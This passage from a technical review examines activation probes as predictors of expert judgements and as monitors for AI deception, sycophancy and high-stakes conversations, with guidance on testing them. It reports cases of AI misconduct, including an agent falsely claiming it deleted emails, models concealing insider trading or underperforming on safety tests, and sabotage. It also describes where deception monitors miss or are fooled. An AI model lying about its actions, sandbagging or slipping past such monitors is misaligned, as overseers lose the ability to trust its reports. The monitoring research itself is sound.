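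The assumptions behind the calculation are probably wrong, since it is hard to believe that the probe is almost perfect. The raters may share a habit, such as preferring longer answers, that the probe has learned. If one person's "tie" and another's "answer A" count as a disagreement, this also lowers human agreement without affecting a probe that always has to pick an answer.

### Other uses for the same labels

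In a smaller test, Mukherjee and Sitaram gave the lens probe 256 human labels for each of six judges on four benchmarks. The probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 56.8% for the one-order verdict, 60.0% for the combined verdict, 58.1% for a majority vote over five sampled verdicts, and 61.7% when the judge was told to ignore length and position. The probe was 17 to 21 points ahead of these alternatives on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but 1 to 5 points behind them on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

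The paper describes this as a comparison with the same labels, but none of the alternatives learns from labels. A regression on the verdict and the length of the answers, as in Bridge, would be a fairer comparison and would probably be hard to beat. Based on the table above, the length-only rule averages about 72% on these four benchmarks, although that estimate may rest on more than 256 labels.

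Fine-tuning does use the labels. *LoRA* is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The team compared it with the lens probe on four judges and three benchmarks, again with 256 labels.

| Method | Average | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 55.0% | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Lens probe | 63.4% | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
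| LoRA | 72.4% | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% |

The probe's average gain was about half of LoRA's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety benchmark, the probe scored 7.5 points below the model's verdict, while LoRA scored 8.6 points above it. This is the paper's most worrying result for a team whose experts rate safety.

A test of full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, had the opposite outcome. It used one judge, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, with 3,349 labels for fitting and 590 items for testing. The original judge got 70.0% of the test items right, the fine-tuned one 65.9%, and the lens probe 75.3%. Most of the drop from fine-tuning was on the safety items, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the other items, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, but the probe scored 78.1%.

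The team trained this judge once with default settings, and acknowledges that a better-tuned run might avoid the drop. LoRA's success with far fewer labels also suggests that the training setup caused it. The probe's clear advantage is its size. It has 41 numbers to fit and takes up 164 bytes, while the fine-tuned model has 23.6 billion weights and takes up 94 gigabytes.

A probe can also help decide which items to send to experts. Its confidence is measured by how far its predicted probability is from 50%. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, while the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. In a simulated workflow that required at least 90% accuracy on automatic decisions, the probe could decide every item in RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easy RewardBench items, but all the hard, subjective items went to people. On JudgeBench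 and HH-RLHF, the probe's confidence was no more useful than the judge's, as with accuracy.

### Rating one answer at a time

The clinicians in the running example rate each transcript on a rubric rather than comparing pairs, so there is no second answer that could be preferred for its length or position. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected activations to offer no advantage in this setting. They tested this on 80 items from each of two sets of human ratings in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha.

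On Samiksha, the judges' written scores had an average rank correlation of −0.006 with the human ratings, and a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.017. On Pariksha, the judges' correlation was 0.013 and the probe's was −0.053. The team takes this to confirm that the probe has no advantage when no surface feature misleads the judge.

But the verdicts also failed to predict the ratings, and if neither method can predict them at all, we can't infer much about what would happen with judges that work. It is also difficult to fit a probe with about 41 weights on fewer than 80 items, and a correlation from 80 items has a standard error of about 0.11 for any one judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which shares both authors, found appreciable agreement between AI judges and people on two Indian-language benchmarks, so the correlations of zero here may also reflect a problem with the set-up.

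Lai and colleagues improved ratings of single answers by combining layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram accept that result and suggest that activations help whenever the error arises at the output stage, for instance because the judge's rating probabilities are badly calibrated. That is plausible, but the surface-confound score can't detect such cases because it covers only one of several causes of bad verdicts.

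### Expert judgements of creative writing

*JudgeBreak*, a benchmark presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the most striking figures for expert labels. It covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres of writing. It compares probes fitted to the activations of Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge and with *reward models*. Developers normally use reward models, which give each answer a single quality score, to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer.

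The probes picked the preferred text in 78.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge without examples. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so much of their lead probably comes from large gains in a minority of settings. On academic reviews and advertising copy, for instance, the probes reached 85% and the alternatives 57%.

Choosing the right layer added 8 points on average, as much as the probes' whole lead. If the team chose layers using the same texts it used to measure accuracy, some or all of that lead may not be real. The selected layers also did not transfer from one model architecture to another.

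On creative writing, the probes matched experts' preferences 96% of the time, while the reward models matched them only 11–15% of the time. This held for all 14 dimensions the experts rated. The team suggests that training on ordinary human preferences can produce scores opposite to expert taste.

The off-the-shelf reward model was wrong 85–89% of the time, so reversing its choices would make it right that often. A dozen expert labels would be enough to show that it needed reversing. Most of the 80-point gap thus comes from knowing which way the experts lean, which the probes learned from the labels and the reward model had no chance to learn. It is more informative to compare the probes' 96% with the reversed model's 85–89%, which still leaves the probes ahead by 7–11 points.

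The errors go in the same direction on all 14 dimensions, which also fits a single large difference between the texts better than 14 separate misjudgements. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models had several biases, including towards certain lengths and the styles of particular language models. If most of the texts that the experts liked came from one source, such as human writers, and most of the others came from a chatbot, a reward model that scores chatbot style higher would be wrong nearly every time. A probe could then reach 96% by recognising the source. Testing the probe on pairs from the same source would show whether it had learned finer distinctions.

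The team used DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, to optimise the instructions for one competing judge, GPT-5.4. This narrowed the gap with the probes on some tasks, but GPT-5.4 still changed its answers when the order of the texts changed, and it still did worse than the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks.

Where annotators disagreed, no method worked well. On preferences from people in different countries and on Chatbot Arena votes about creativity, every method reached only about 57% accuracy. If the labels set that limit, two such raters would agree only about 51% of the time, by the same formula as for MT-Bench. Groups of raters with different standards could also produce the same limit.

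Verdicts on creative writing can also be inaccurate when length is not a confound. *Beyond Correctness* presents 1,800 human-annotated pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for length and factual accuracy. Standard reward models got 52.7% of them right, and language models used as judges got 53.9%. A length-only rule should be near chance on these pairs, so going by the surface-confound score, one would not read activations, even though the verdicts could improve a lot. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring reached 81.8%, so verdicts can also improve without reading activations.

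### Grading search results

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* that probes help some models and not others. Developers evaluate search engines by having people grade how well a passage answers a query. The team used 11,386 passages for 54 queries, graded from 0 to 3. They asked six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to grade the same passages, and fitted a linear probe to each model's activations at the end of the prompt.

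All passages for a query stayed on the same side of the split, so the probe was never tested on a query it had seen in training. The team chose the layer and the penalty on separate validation queries, then tested the probe once on new queries. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. People gave the top grade to 5.7% of passages.

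| Model | Top grades given | Agreement, verdict | Agreement, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 0.430 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 37.0% | 0.239 | 0.393 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.5% | 0.242 | 0.321 |

The probe clearly helped Llama, Aya and Gemma, all of which graded far too generously. For the three Qwen models, the differences between probe and verdict are small compared with the variation between test rounds. When grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant and the rest as not relevant, the verdicts of all three Qwen models beat their probes by about 0.05 to 0.06.

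Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that some models represent relevance internally but distort it when they write a grade. Girrbach and colleagues similarly found that a probe can work well where a model's rating probabilities are badly calibrated. But kappa also drops when a model ranks passages well and grades them all too high. A regression on the written grades would correct part of this error without using activations. Bernardelle and colleagues did not test one, so it is unknown how much of Aya's improvement goes beyond such a correction.

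Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts agreed with people better than the probes did, even though the verdicts used no human grades and the probes had about 9,100 available for fitting and selection in each test round.

The team then used the predicted grades to rank the search systems from the original evaluation. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probes' grades usually reproduced the official ranking better than the written grades did. But the written grades were sometimes closer at the very top of the ranking, which matters most to a developer who wants to know which system is best.

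### Recovered knowledge or better labels?

The probe may outperform the judge's verdict because the judge's activations already contain the right assessment, which the probe recovers but the output stage loses. It could also do better because it was trained on labels from the same distribution it is tested on, while the judge was given no such labels.

The best evidence that probes recover knowledge from the model comes from methods that beat prompting with few or no labels, such as the unsupervised probes of Maiya and colleagues. The signal that remained on LLMBar after the surface controls must also come from the activations, because no number of labels could produce 68.6% accuracy on new items if the activations contained nothing relevant.

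On LLMBar, though, activations beat the verdict only when labels were used. The average over layers, which uses no labels, was as bad as the verdict, while a weighted combination of the same layers, fitted to labels, was right three quarters of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a probe fitted on LLMBar on RewardBench 2, it scored 29 points lower. Probes fitted on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. These results suggest that the probes had not found a general representation of answer quality.

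Moving a probe to a new judge worked somewhat better. The team fitted a lens probe on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining one. On LLMBar, the probe beat the new judge's verdicts by 8 points and helped 78% of the judges. It did 1 point worse than the verdicts on JudgeBench and 3 points worse on RewardBench 2. The labels still came from the same benchmark each time, so the LLMBar gain shows that different models encode something similar about its answers, but not that the probe could do without its labels. Adding length as an input raised the LLMBar gain to 32 points, but most of that comes from the length rule.

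An experiment on the judges' internals also counts against a simple version of the first reading. If a judge's activations encoded which answer was better and a bias towards length overrode that information, removing the bias should make the judge more accurate. Taking the direction that encodes length out of the activations eliminated the bias, and even reversed it slightly, but did not improve agreement with the human labels.

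Both readings can be partly right. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven judges and found that each type of bias shifts the activations along its own few directions. If signs of quality also have their own directions, the model already represents them, and labels could teach the probe which ones the raters care about.

Labels from the right source also help without probes. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories with human preference labels. These models agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge that had not been given such labels. The 5-point gain is roughly similar in size to the probes' average lead over the combined verdict in the 50-judge comparison, but it took far more labels.

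To separate the readings, a team could train three predictors on the same labels. These would be a probe on the judge, a regression on the judge's verdict, the length and other visible features, and a probe on a model that had read the text without being asked to judge it. If the regression did as well as the probe on the judge, the team would not need activations. If the probe on the model that only read the text did as well, the useful information would come from the representation of the text, and there would be no hidden verdict to recover. With 100 scored transcripts, the clinicians' team could run both comparisons in an afternoon, but could detect only large differences.

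## Can conduct such as deception be scored from activations?

The predictors described so far score the quality of a text. A team may also want to know whether an AI system did something wrong, such as lying to a user. Suppose a chatbot in the clinicians' backlog tells a user that it has alerted a crisis line. The reply may be kind and well written, but its honesty depends on whether the chatbot sent the alert and what it had reason to believe.

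Researchers have fitted probes to detect conduct including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user against the facts) and replies that could harm someone. They have also fitted probes for high-stakes situations, which are a feature of the conversation more than of the AI system's conduct. Nearly all the labels in this work come from the design of the test material or from another language model, and very few come from experts.

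### Reading the acting model or replaying its transcript

Developers can read the acting model's activations while it writes. The model computes them anyway, so this adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that Llama-3.3-70B performs about 140 billion operations per token, and a probe on its activations about 16,000.

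Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-4o or Gemini 3, two of the chatbots in the clinical study, because their weights are closed. They can only *replay* the transcript, which means giving it to an open model and reading that model's activations. Replay needs a full pass through the open model, so it takes about as much compute as asking an AI judge of the same size for a one-word verdict.

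The two kinds of reading can also contain different information. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and a transcript may not show what the acting model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore uses data in which a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

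*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes tests that nobody can solve from the transcript alone. In one, the researchers keep a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer, and discard responses that mention the answer key. A second model replaying the transcript might detect that the final answer is wrong, but it couldn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The activations of the model that gave the answer might show the difference.

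Replay is less limiting when a lie contradicts the record. If the chatbot claims it contacted the crisis line but the log shows it never did, another model or a person can find the contradiction.

### High-stakes situations

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short texts describing high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail, and low-stakes ones, such as the design of a park. They fitted probes to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, a layer they chose by cross-validation on these texts. Most of their experiments used an *attention probe*, which has one set of weights that scores each token and another that determines how much each token counts.

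They tested it on six other data sets, including medical reports, texts about mental health and conversations with chatbots. The average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for asking Llama-3.3-70B directly. Another table gives Llama's figure as 0.970, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

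GPT-4o also labelled the test texts. The team removed texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, so the AUROC measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's clear-cut labels. Team members checked samples by hand and agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with one another. Their checks are not equivalent to having doctors score the medical reports.

On the mental health texts, which are the closest to the clinicians' transcripts, the probes did worse than almost all the alternatives, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. On data sets where they could add labelled examples from the same source, 32 examples were enough to improve the probe, and with more examples it did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

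McKenzie and colleagues also used the probe as a first filter. They sent the texts with scores closest to the median to a larger model and averaged the two scores, which often matched the larger model's accuracy with less compute. The median was a sensible place to look for doubtful cases because half the test texts were high-stakes. If only 10% of the clinicians' transcripts are unsafe, the doubtful ones are more likely to be near the cutoff for the top 10% of scores. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for real deployments.

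In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) repeated part of this work with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted five probes to 3,000 of the same synthetic texts. On held-out synthetic texts, the probes' AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.996. On 2,984 real conversations from HH-RLHF, labelled by GPT-4o, every probe's AUROC fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the best reached 0.774. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe had reached about 0.96 on that data set.

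Model size is probably not the main reason for the gap, though Bajwa and Poesio suggest that it explains it. McKenzie and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, and its probe averaged 0.887 over the six data sets, only 0.029 less than the larger model's. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training texts, chose the layer by a different rule and left out the tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. Any of these differences could matter, so a team that copies a published probe should expect to measure its accuracy again.

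### Deception and sycophancy

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The training examples come in pairs, with a system prompt that describes an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both, a user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same true statement, which the researchers cut off before the end. The system prompt determines each example's label.

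One team fitted a logistic regression probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested it on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the probe's AUROC was 0.964 on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

The two statements in a training pair are identical, so the probe can't learn which words liars use. It could still learn to detect the instruction to be deceptive. The probe is applied only to the assistant's tokens, but their activations carry information from everything before them, including the system prompt.

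Bajwa and Poesio's results with Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. In the AI Liar data set, each honest answer is paired with one that has the same wording but is deceptive because of the situation in the system prompt. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. In the role-play scenarios, where the situation is the same and only the answer differs, the best probe reached 0.706. The probes therefore did much worse when they had to distinguish a true answer from a false one than when the prompt revealed the label. The higher figure for Apollo's probe suggests that probes can do better on a larger model. In both tests, Llama was processing answers supplied with the data, so the results are little evidence of how well a probe would detect the model's own lies.

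The sycophancy data have a similar weakness. A user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant agrees or gives the right answer. Agreeing with a false belief counts as sycophantic. Agreeing with a true one doesn't, and such replies make up 29% of the negative training examples. A detector that only recognised agreement would rank all sycophantic replies above the 71% of negatives that disagree and tie with the other 29%, which gives an AUROC of

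0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855

The best probe reached 0.879 on new arithmetic questions. If that test has the same mix of replies, the probe barely outperformed a detector of agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. These labels, too, are determined by how the dataset was built.

A probe's name may also describe a broader behaviour than its training data cover. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, including one of Apollo's, and notes that some "deception" probes are in effect trained to detect lies. An agent can deceive without saying anything false, for instance by not mentioning that it skipped half the task. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

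### AgentDecept: replaying Gemini through GLM

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked in simulated email, shopping and other everyday applications, under pressures such as a conflicting order from someone in authority or a corrupted file. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

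Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled each run by comparing the agent's reports with the log of its actions. It judged every run three times, and at least two judgements had to agree. It was one of the nine agents in the study, so it judged some of its own runs. The team marked doubtful cases for human review but reports no human labels, and no expert scored the runs.

The team then replayed the runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a logistic regression to its activations at layer 27. This probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest of these. The main test used 332 Gemini runs, of which 37 contained a *falsification*, an explicit claim that the log contradicts. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 7 of the 37 (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

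A smaller example shows how both results can be true. A detector scores 10 deceptive runs and 100 honest ones. Two deceptive runs score highest, followed by two honest runs, the other eight deceptive runs, and then the other 98 honest runs. Of the 1,000 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest run, the deceptive run has the lower score in only 16, because each of the two high-scoring honest runs outscores eight deceptive ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.984. A false-positive rate of 1% allows one false alarm, so the threshold has to be above the second honest run's score, and the detector catches only two of the ten deceptive runs. Allowing a second false alarm would let it catch all ten. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the detection rate depends on the few highest-scoring honest runs, which have little effect on AUROC because it averages over all thresholds.

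The 1% false-alarm rate in AgentDecept is also per turn, not per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag 15% of honest runs. The AUROC of 0.979 shows that the share flagged on this test was lower. It means that about 229 of the 10,915 pairs of one honest and one deceptive run are in the wrong order. Every honest run flagged at the 1% threshold scores higher than the 30 deceptive runs the probe missed, so it accounts for at least 30 of those misordered pairs. At most seven of the 295 honest runs could therefore have been flagged.

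Even so, such a detector would be hard to use for rare conduct. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are deceptive, and the detector catches 18.9% of them while flagging 1% of the honest runs. It would find about 19 deceptive runs and raise 99 false alarms. The catch rate is also uncertain, because catching 7 out of 37 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 34%.

Since the labels depend on contradictions within the record, GLM had access to the same evidence as the labelling model. The result shows that a replaying model's activations carry information about such contradictions, but it isn't evidence that they reveal what Gemini believed. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the probe with GLM's own verdicts on the same runs, so the activations may contain no information beyond what GLM would have reported if asked. The result mostly concerns falsification, because only 2 of the 39 deceptive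 runs in the test involved concealment or evasion alone.

### How many labelled examples does a conduct probe need?

If 10% of the clinicians' 100 scored transcripts are unsafe, a probe has only 10 examples of what it should detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on as few as one positive example. The probes had to recognise spam emails in one task and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B in the other. An answer counted as dishonest if the model, under pressure, contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally. The labels came with the existing data sets, and the study used no expert scores.

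With 1 to 10 positive examples, probes did better with as many negatives as possible (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) than with equal numbers of each. AUROC rose by about 0.05 on both tasks, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives barely changed AUROC.

A simple type of probe shows why. It takes the average activation vector of the positives, subtracts the average of the negatives, and uses the difference as its weights. If single examples have variance σ² in some direction, the variance of the difference is

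σ²/(number of positives) + σ²/(number of negatives)

With five positives and five negatives, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. More negatives can't reduce it further, because the remaining noise comes from the five positives. With 100 positives, the noise is so small that halving it hardly matters.

The clinicians' team could use all the unread transcripts as extra negatives without scoring them, because about 90% are safe. The unsafe ones would shrink the difference between the two averages by about 10% but would not, on average, change its direction. This works for the simple probe above, though perhaps less well for other probes.

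Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these messages helped the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made these probes worse, probably because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. The results may be optimistic for conduct that is harder to recognise, because spam is easy to recognise and the team kept only examples that the model answered correctly.

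The number of examples needed also depends on how varied the conduct is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target covers four to six kinds of case. The cases for instruction-following include needless refusals and replies that contradict a supplied document.

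| Target | Examples until AUROC levels off | Examples of one kind for half the gain on that kind | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | mostly 110–350 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 350 or more | 11 | 0.80 |

A single kind of case was about equally easy to learn for all three targets, but the targets differed in how much examples of one kind helped with the others. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind were enough to cover nearly all the rest. For instructions, a mixed set had to be about five times as large as a set of the right kind to work as well. With real examples, the targets ranked in the same order, but examples of one kind helped less with the others.

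GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes cases. For the other two targets, the label built into each example had to match the labels of two AI judges, and Checkervarty reports hand checks of 30–40% of the samples. None of these labels are expert scores, but the same reasoning applies to expert scores. A chatbot that misses signs of suicide risk and one that never guides the user to human help fail in different ways. If examples of one kind of failure don't help to detect another, 10 unsafe transcripts spread evenly over five kinds provide only two useful examples of each. The team can check this by fitting a probe to one kind and testing it on another.

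Two other techniques are meant to get more from the same labels. A *prompted probe* reads the activations after an added question, like the clinicians' probe described earlier. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes one that uses the question "Did you lie?" after the acting model's answer. A question at the end adds little computation because the activations for the earlier text already exist. The other technique uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts each activation vector into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers fit the probe to the features that differ most between the classes, such as the top 1,024 in Tyagi and Heimersheim's version.

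*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) examined both techniques. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some of its probes on GPT-4o did better than asking the model directly. Their own probes did so only with labelled examples from the test setting. They attribute the difference to their less familiar test data and the effort they put into the competing prompts. They left out sparse autoencoders because other studies had found them unreliable for monitoring.

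### What do compliance detectors respond to?

A probe can predict the labels for conduct without using the standard that defines the conduct. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) tested this for compliance with written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They used the same difference between two averages as above, mostly on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Each text contained a rule and a case from one of 20 fields. They then refitted the probe to altered texts.

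| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rule and case | 0.952 |
| Case without the rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| Rule without the case | 0.563 |

The probe did just as well without the rule. In these data, cases that break a rule also sound like violations, so a detector doesn't need the rule to identify them.

The team therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the case is enough on its own to determine the answer. For example, one rule might require companies to delete data within 90 days, and another might require them to keep it for at least 90. A company that kept its data for 400 days breaks only the first rule, and one that kept it for 30 days breaks only the second. Each rule and each company therefore appears once with a violation and once without. A score that adds a number for the rule to a number for the company cannot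 separate the violations from the compliant cases, because the scores of the two violations would have the same sum as those of the two compliant cases. The detector has to relate the case to the rule. The labels come from comparing numbers, so no expert or model had to supply them.

On 200 such sets of four, the original probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe fitted to the new data reached 0.670. A *guard model*, a language model trained to flag violations of a policy it is given, reached 0.535. An AI judge with 8 billion parameters scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. So the task is solvable, but these models apparently do little of the necessary comparison in a single pass, and a probe can't recover what the model hasn't computed.

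The same problem could affect the clinicians if they revise their rubric, for example to require every reply to mention a crisis line. A probe fitted to the old scores would probably keep flagging the same transcripts, even if the team added the new rule to the prompt. The team would have to refit the probe to new expert scores.

Individual words can also cause a probe to misclassify text. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". The probe could also fail to flag requests for "responsible money laundering".

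One benchmark in the compliance audit, AIReg-Bench, has labels from human experts. The probe predicted them with an AUROC of 0.943, but a classifier that only counted words and never used the rule reached 0.957. The probe's score is therefore not strong evidence that expert judgement can be read from activations.

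## How should such a predictor be tested?

Surface-feature controls can catch a probe that does no better than a word count, as with the compliance probe, and shuffling the labels exposes a procedure that fits noise. A predictor can pass both checks and still fail on the 10,000 transcripts the clinicians have not read. How well a test shows performance on those transcripts depends largely on which items the researchers hold out, how they choose the final version of the predictor, and what they compare it with.

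### Keep related items together

Researchers often split labelled items into training and test sets at random, which is fair only if the items are unrelated. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each and a reference score for every response. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 19%. If 80% of such responses go into the training set at random, about 99% of the test responses will share a prompt with at least one training response.

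A predictor that ignored the response and returned the average reference score of the other three responses to the prompt would correlate with the reference scores at about 0.82 on these data. Yet it would rank the four responses to every prompt in exactly the wrong order, because the higher a response's score, the lower the average of the other three. A probe can learn something similar, since activations carry information about the prompt as well as the response. If the predictor has to work on new prompts, all responses to a prompt must go on the same side of the training-test split, as in the search-grading study by Bernardelle and colleagues.

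The same applies to acting models. Suppose half the transcripts come from chatbot A, which is unsafe 2% of the time, and half from chatbot B, which is unsafe 18% of the time. A probe that only recognises B's style catches 90% of the unsafe transcripts and flags 46% of the safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.72. It would be useless on a third chatbot. To claim that a predictor works on new chatbots, the team has to train it without any transcripts from one chatbot, test it on that chatbot's transcripts, and repeat this for each of the others. With three chatbots, this gives only three results, however many transcripts there are.

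Ratings should also be split by conversation. In the clinical study of suicide risk, each conversation has 15 ratings, so a random split of the ratings would put nearly every conversation on both sides, and the predictor could do well by memorising other clinicians' ratings of the same conversation. The problem is worse with pairs of transcripts. A team that turns 100 transcripts into 4,950 comparisons should first set aside, say, 20 transcripts. That leaves 3,160 pairs for training and 190 for testing, and the team should discard the 1,600 pairs that mix the two groups. If the claim is about clinicians outside the panel, the test should include a clinician whose ratings were not used to fit the predictor.

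Related items also make results look more precise than they are. In Landesberg's data, scores of responses to the same prompt correlate at about 0.75, so 400 responses to 100 prompts give an average only about as precise as 123 unrelated responses would. Landesberg therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

### Choose the layer inside the test

A probe with 40 candidate layers and five candidate penalties has 200 configurations. Suppose none of them works and the labels are evenly split. On 100 test items, each configuration gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their results are independent, the best of the 200 will get about 64% right, and a researcher who reports only that one will seem to have found a signal. With 1,000 test items, the best would get about 54%.

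Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so real configurations are not independent and the bias is usually smaller than this. It can still matter, because in JudgeBreak the choice of layer changed the probes' performance by as much as their whole lead.

*Nested cross-validation* removes this bias without a separate test set. With 100 scored transcripts it works as follows:

1. Divide the transcripts into five groups of 20 and set one group aside.
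2. Divide the other 80 into five groups of 16. For each of the 200 configurations, fit on 64 transcripts and predict the remaining 16, until the configuration has predicted all 80.
3. Pick the configuration that predicted best, refit it on all 80, and predict the 20 transcripts set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four groups set aside.

Each transcript has one prediction, from a probe whose weights, layer and penalty were chosen without using that transcript. The procedure takes 5,005 fits, which require little compute for a linear probe. Related items have to stay together in both the outer and inner splits.

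The five rounds may choose different layers, which is fine because the result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. To get the probe it will use, the team runs step 2 on all 100 transcripts and fits a probe at the layer it selects. The estimate is still rough. If the procedure gets 75 of the 100 right, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either way.

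Any other step that depends on the labels, such as dropping inputs that correlate poorly with the expert scores, also belongs inside the loop. A team that rewrites the judge's instructions by hand can't do that inside the loop, so it needs a set of scored transcripts that nobody looks at until the instructions are final.

### Report how uncertain the agreement is

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) followed that order in *Bloom*. Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that measures how often an acting model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. Language models invent scenarios and play them out with the acting model, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The team refined the judge's set-up by reading transcripts, finalised it, and only then labelled 40 transcripts by hand. They compared these labels with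 scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

The *Fisher transformation* gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* items. It converts *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back. For 0.86, *z* is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.16, so the interval for *r* runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. For 0.75 it runs from about 0.57 to 0.86. (The formula was made for Pearson correlations, and intervals for Spearman correlations should be a little wider.) The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows when the observed correlation is 0.80.

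| Items | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55–0.92 |
| 40 | 0.65–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.72–0.86 |
| 400 | 0.76–0.83 |

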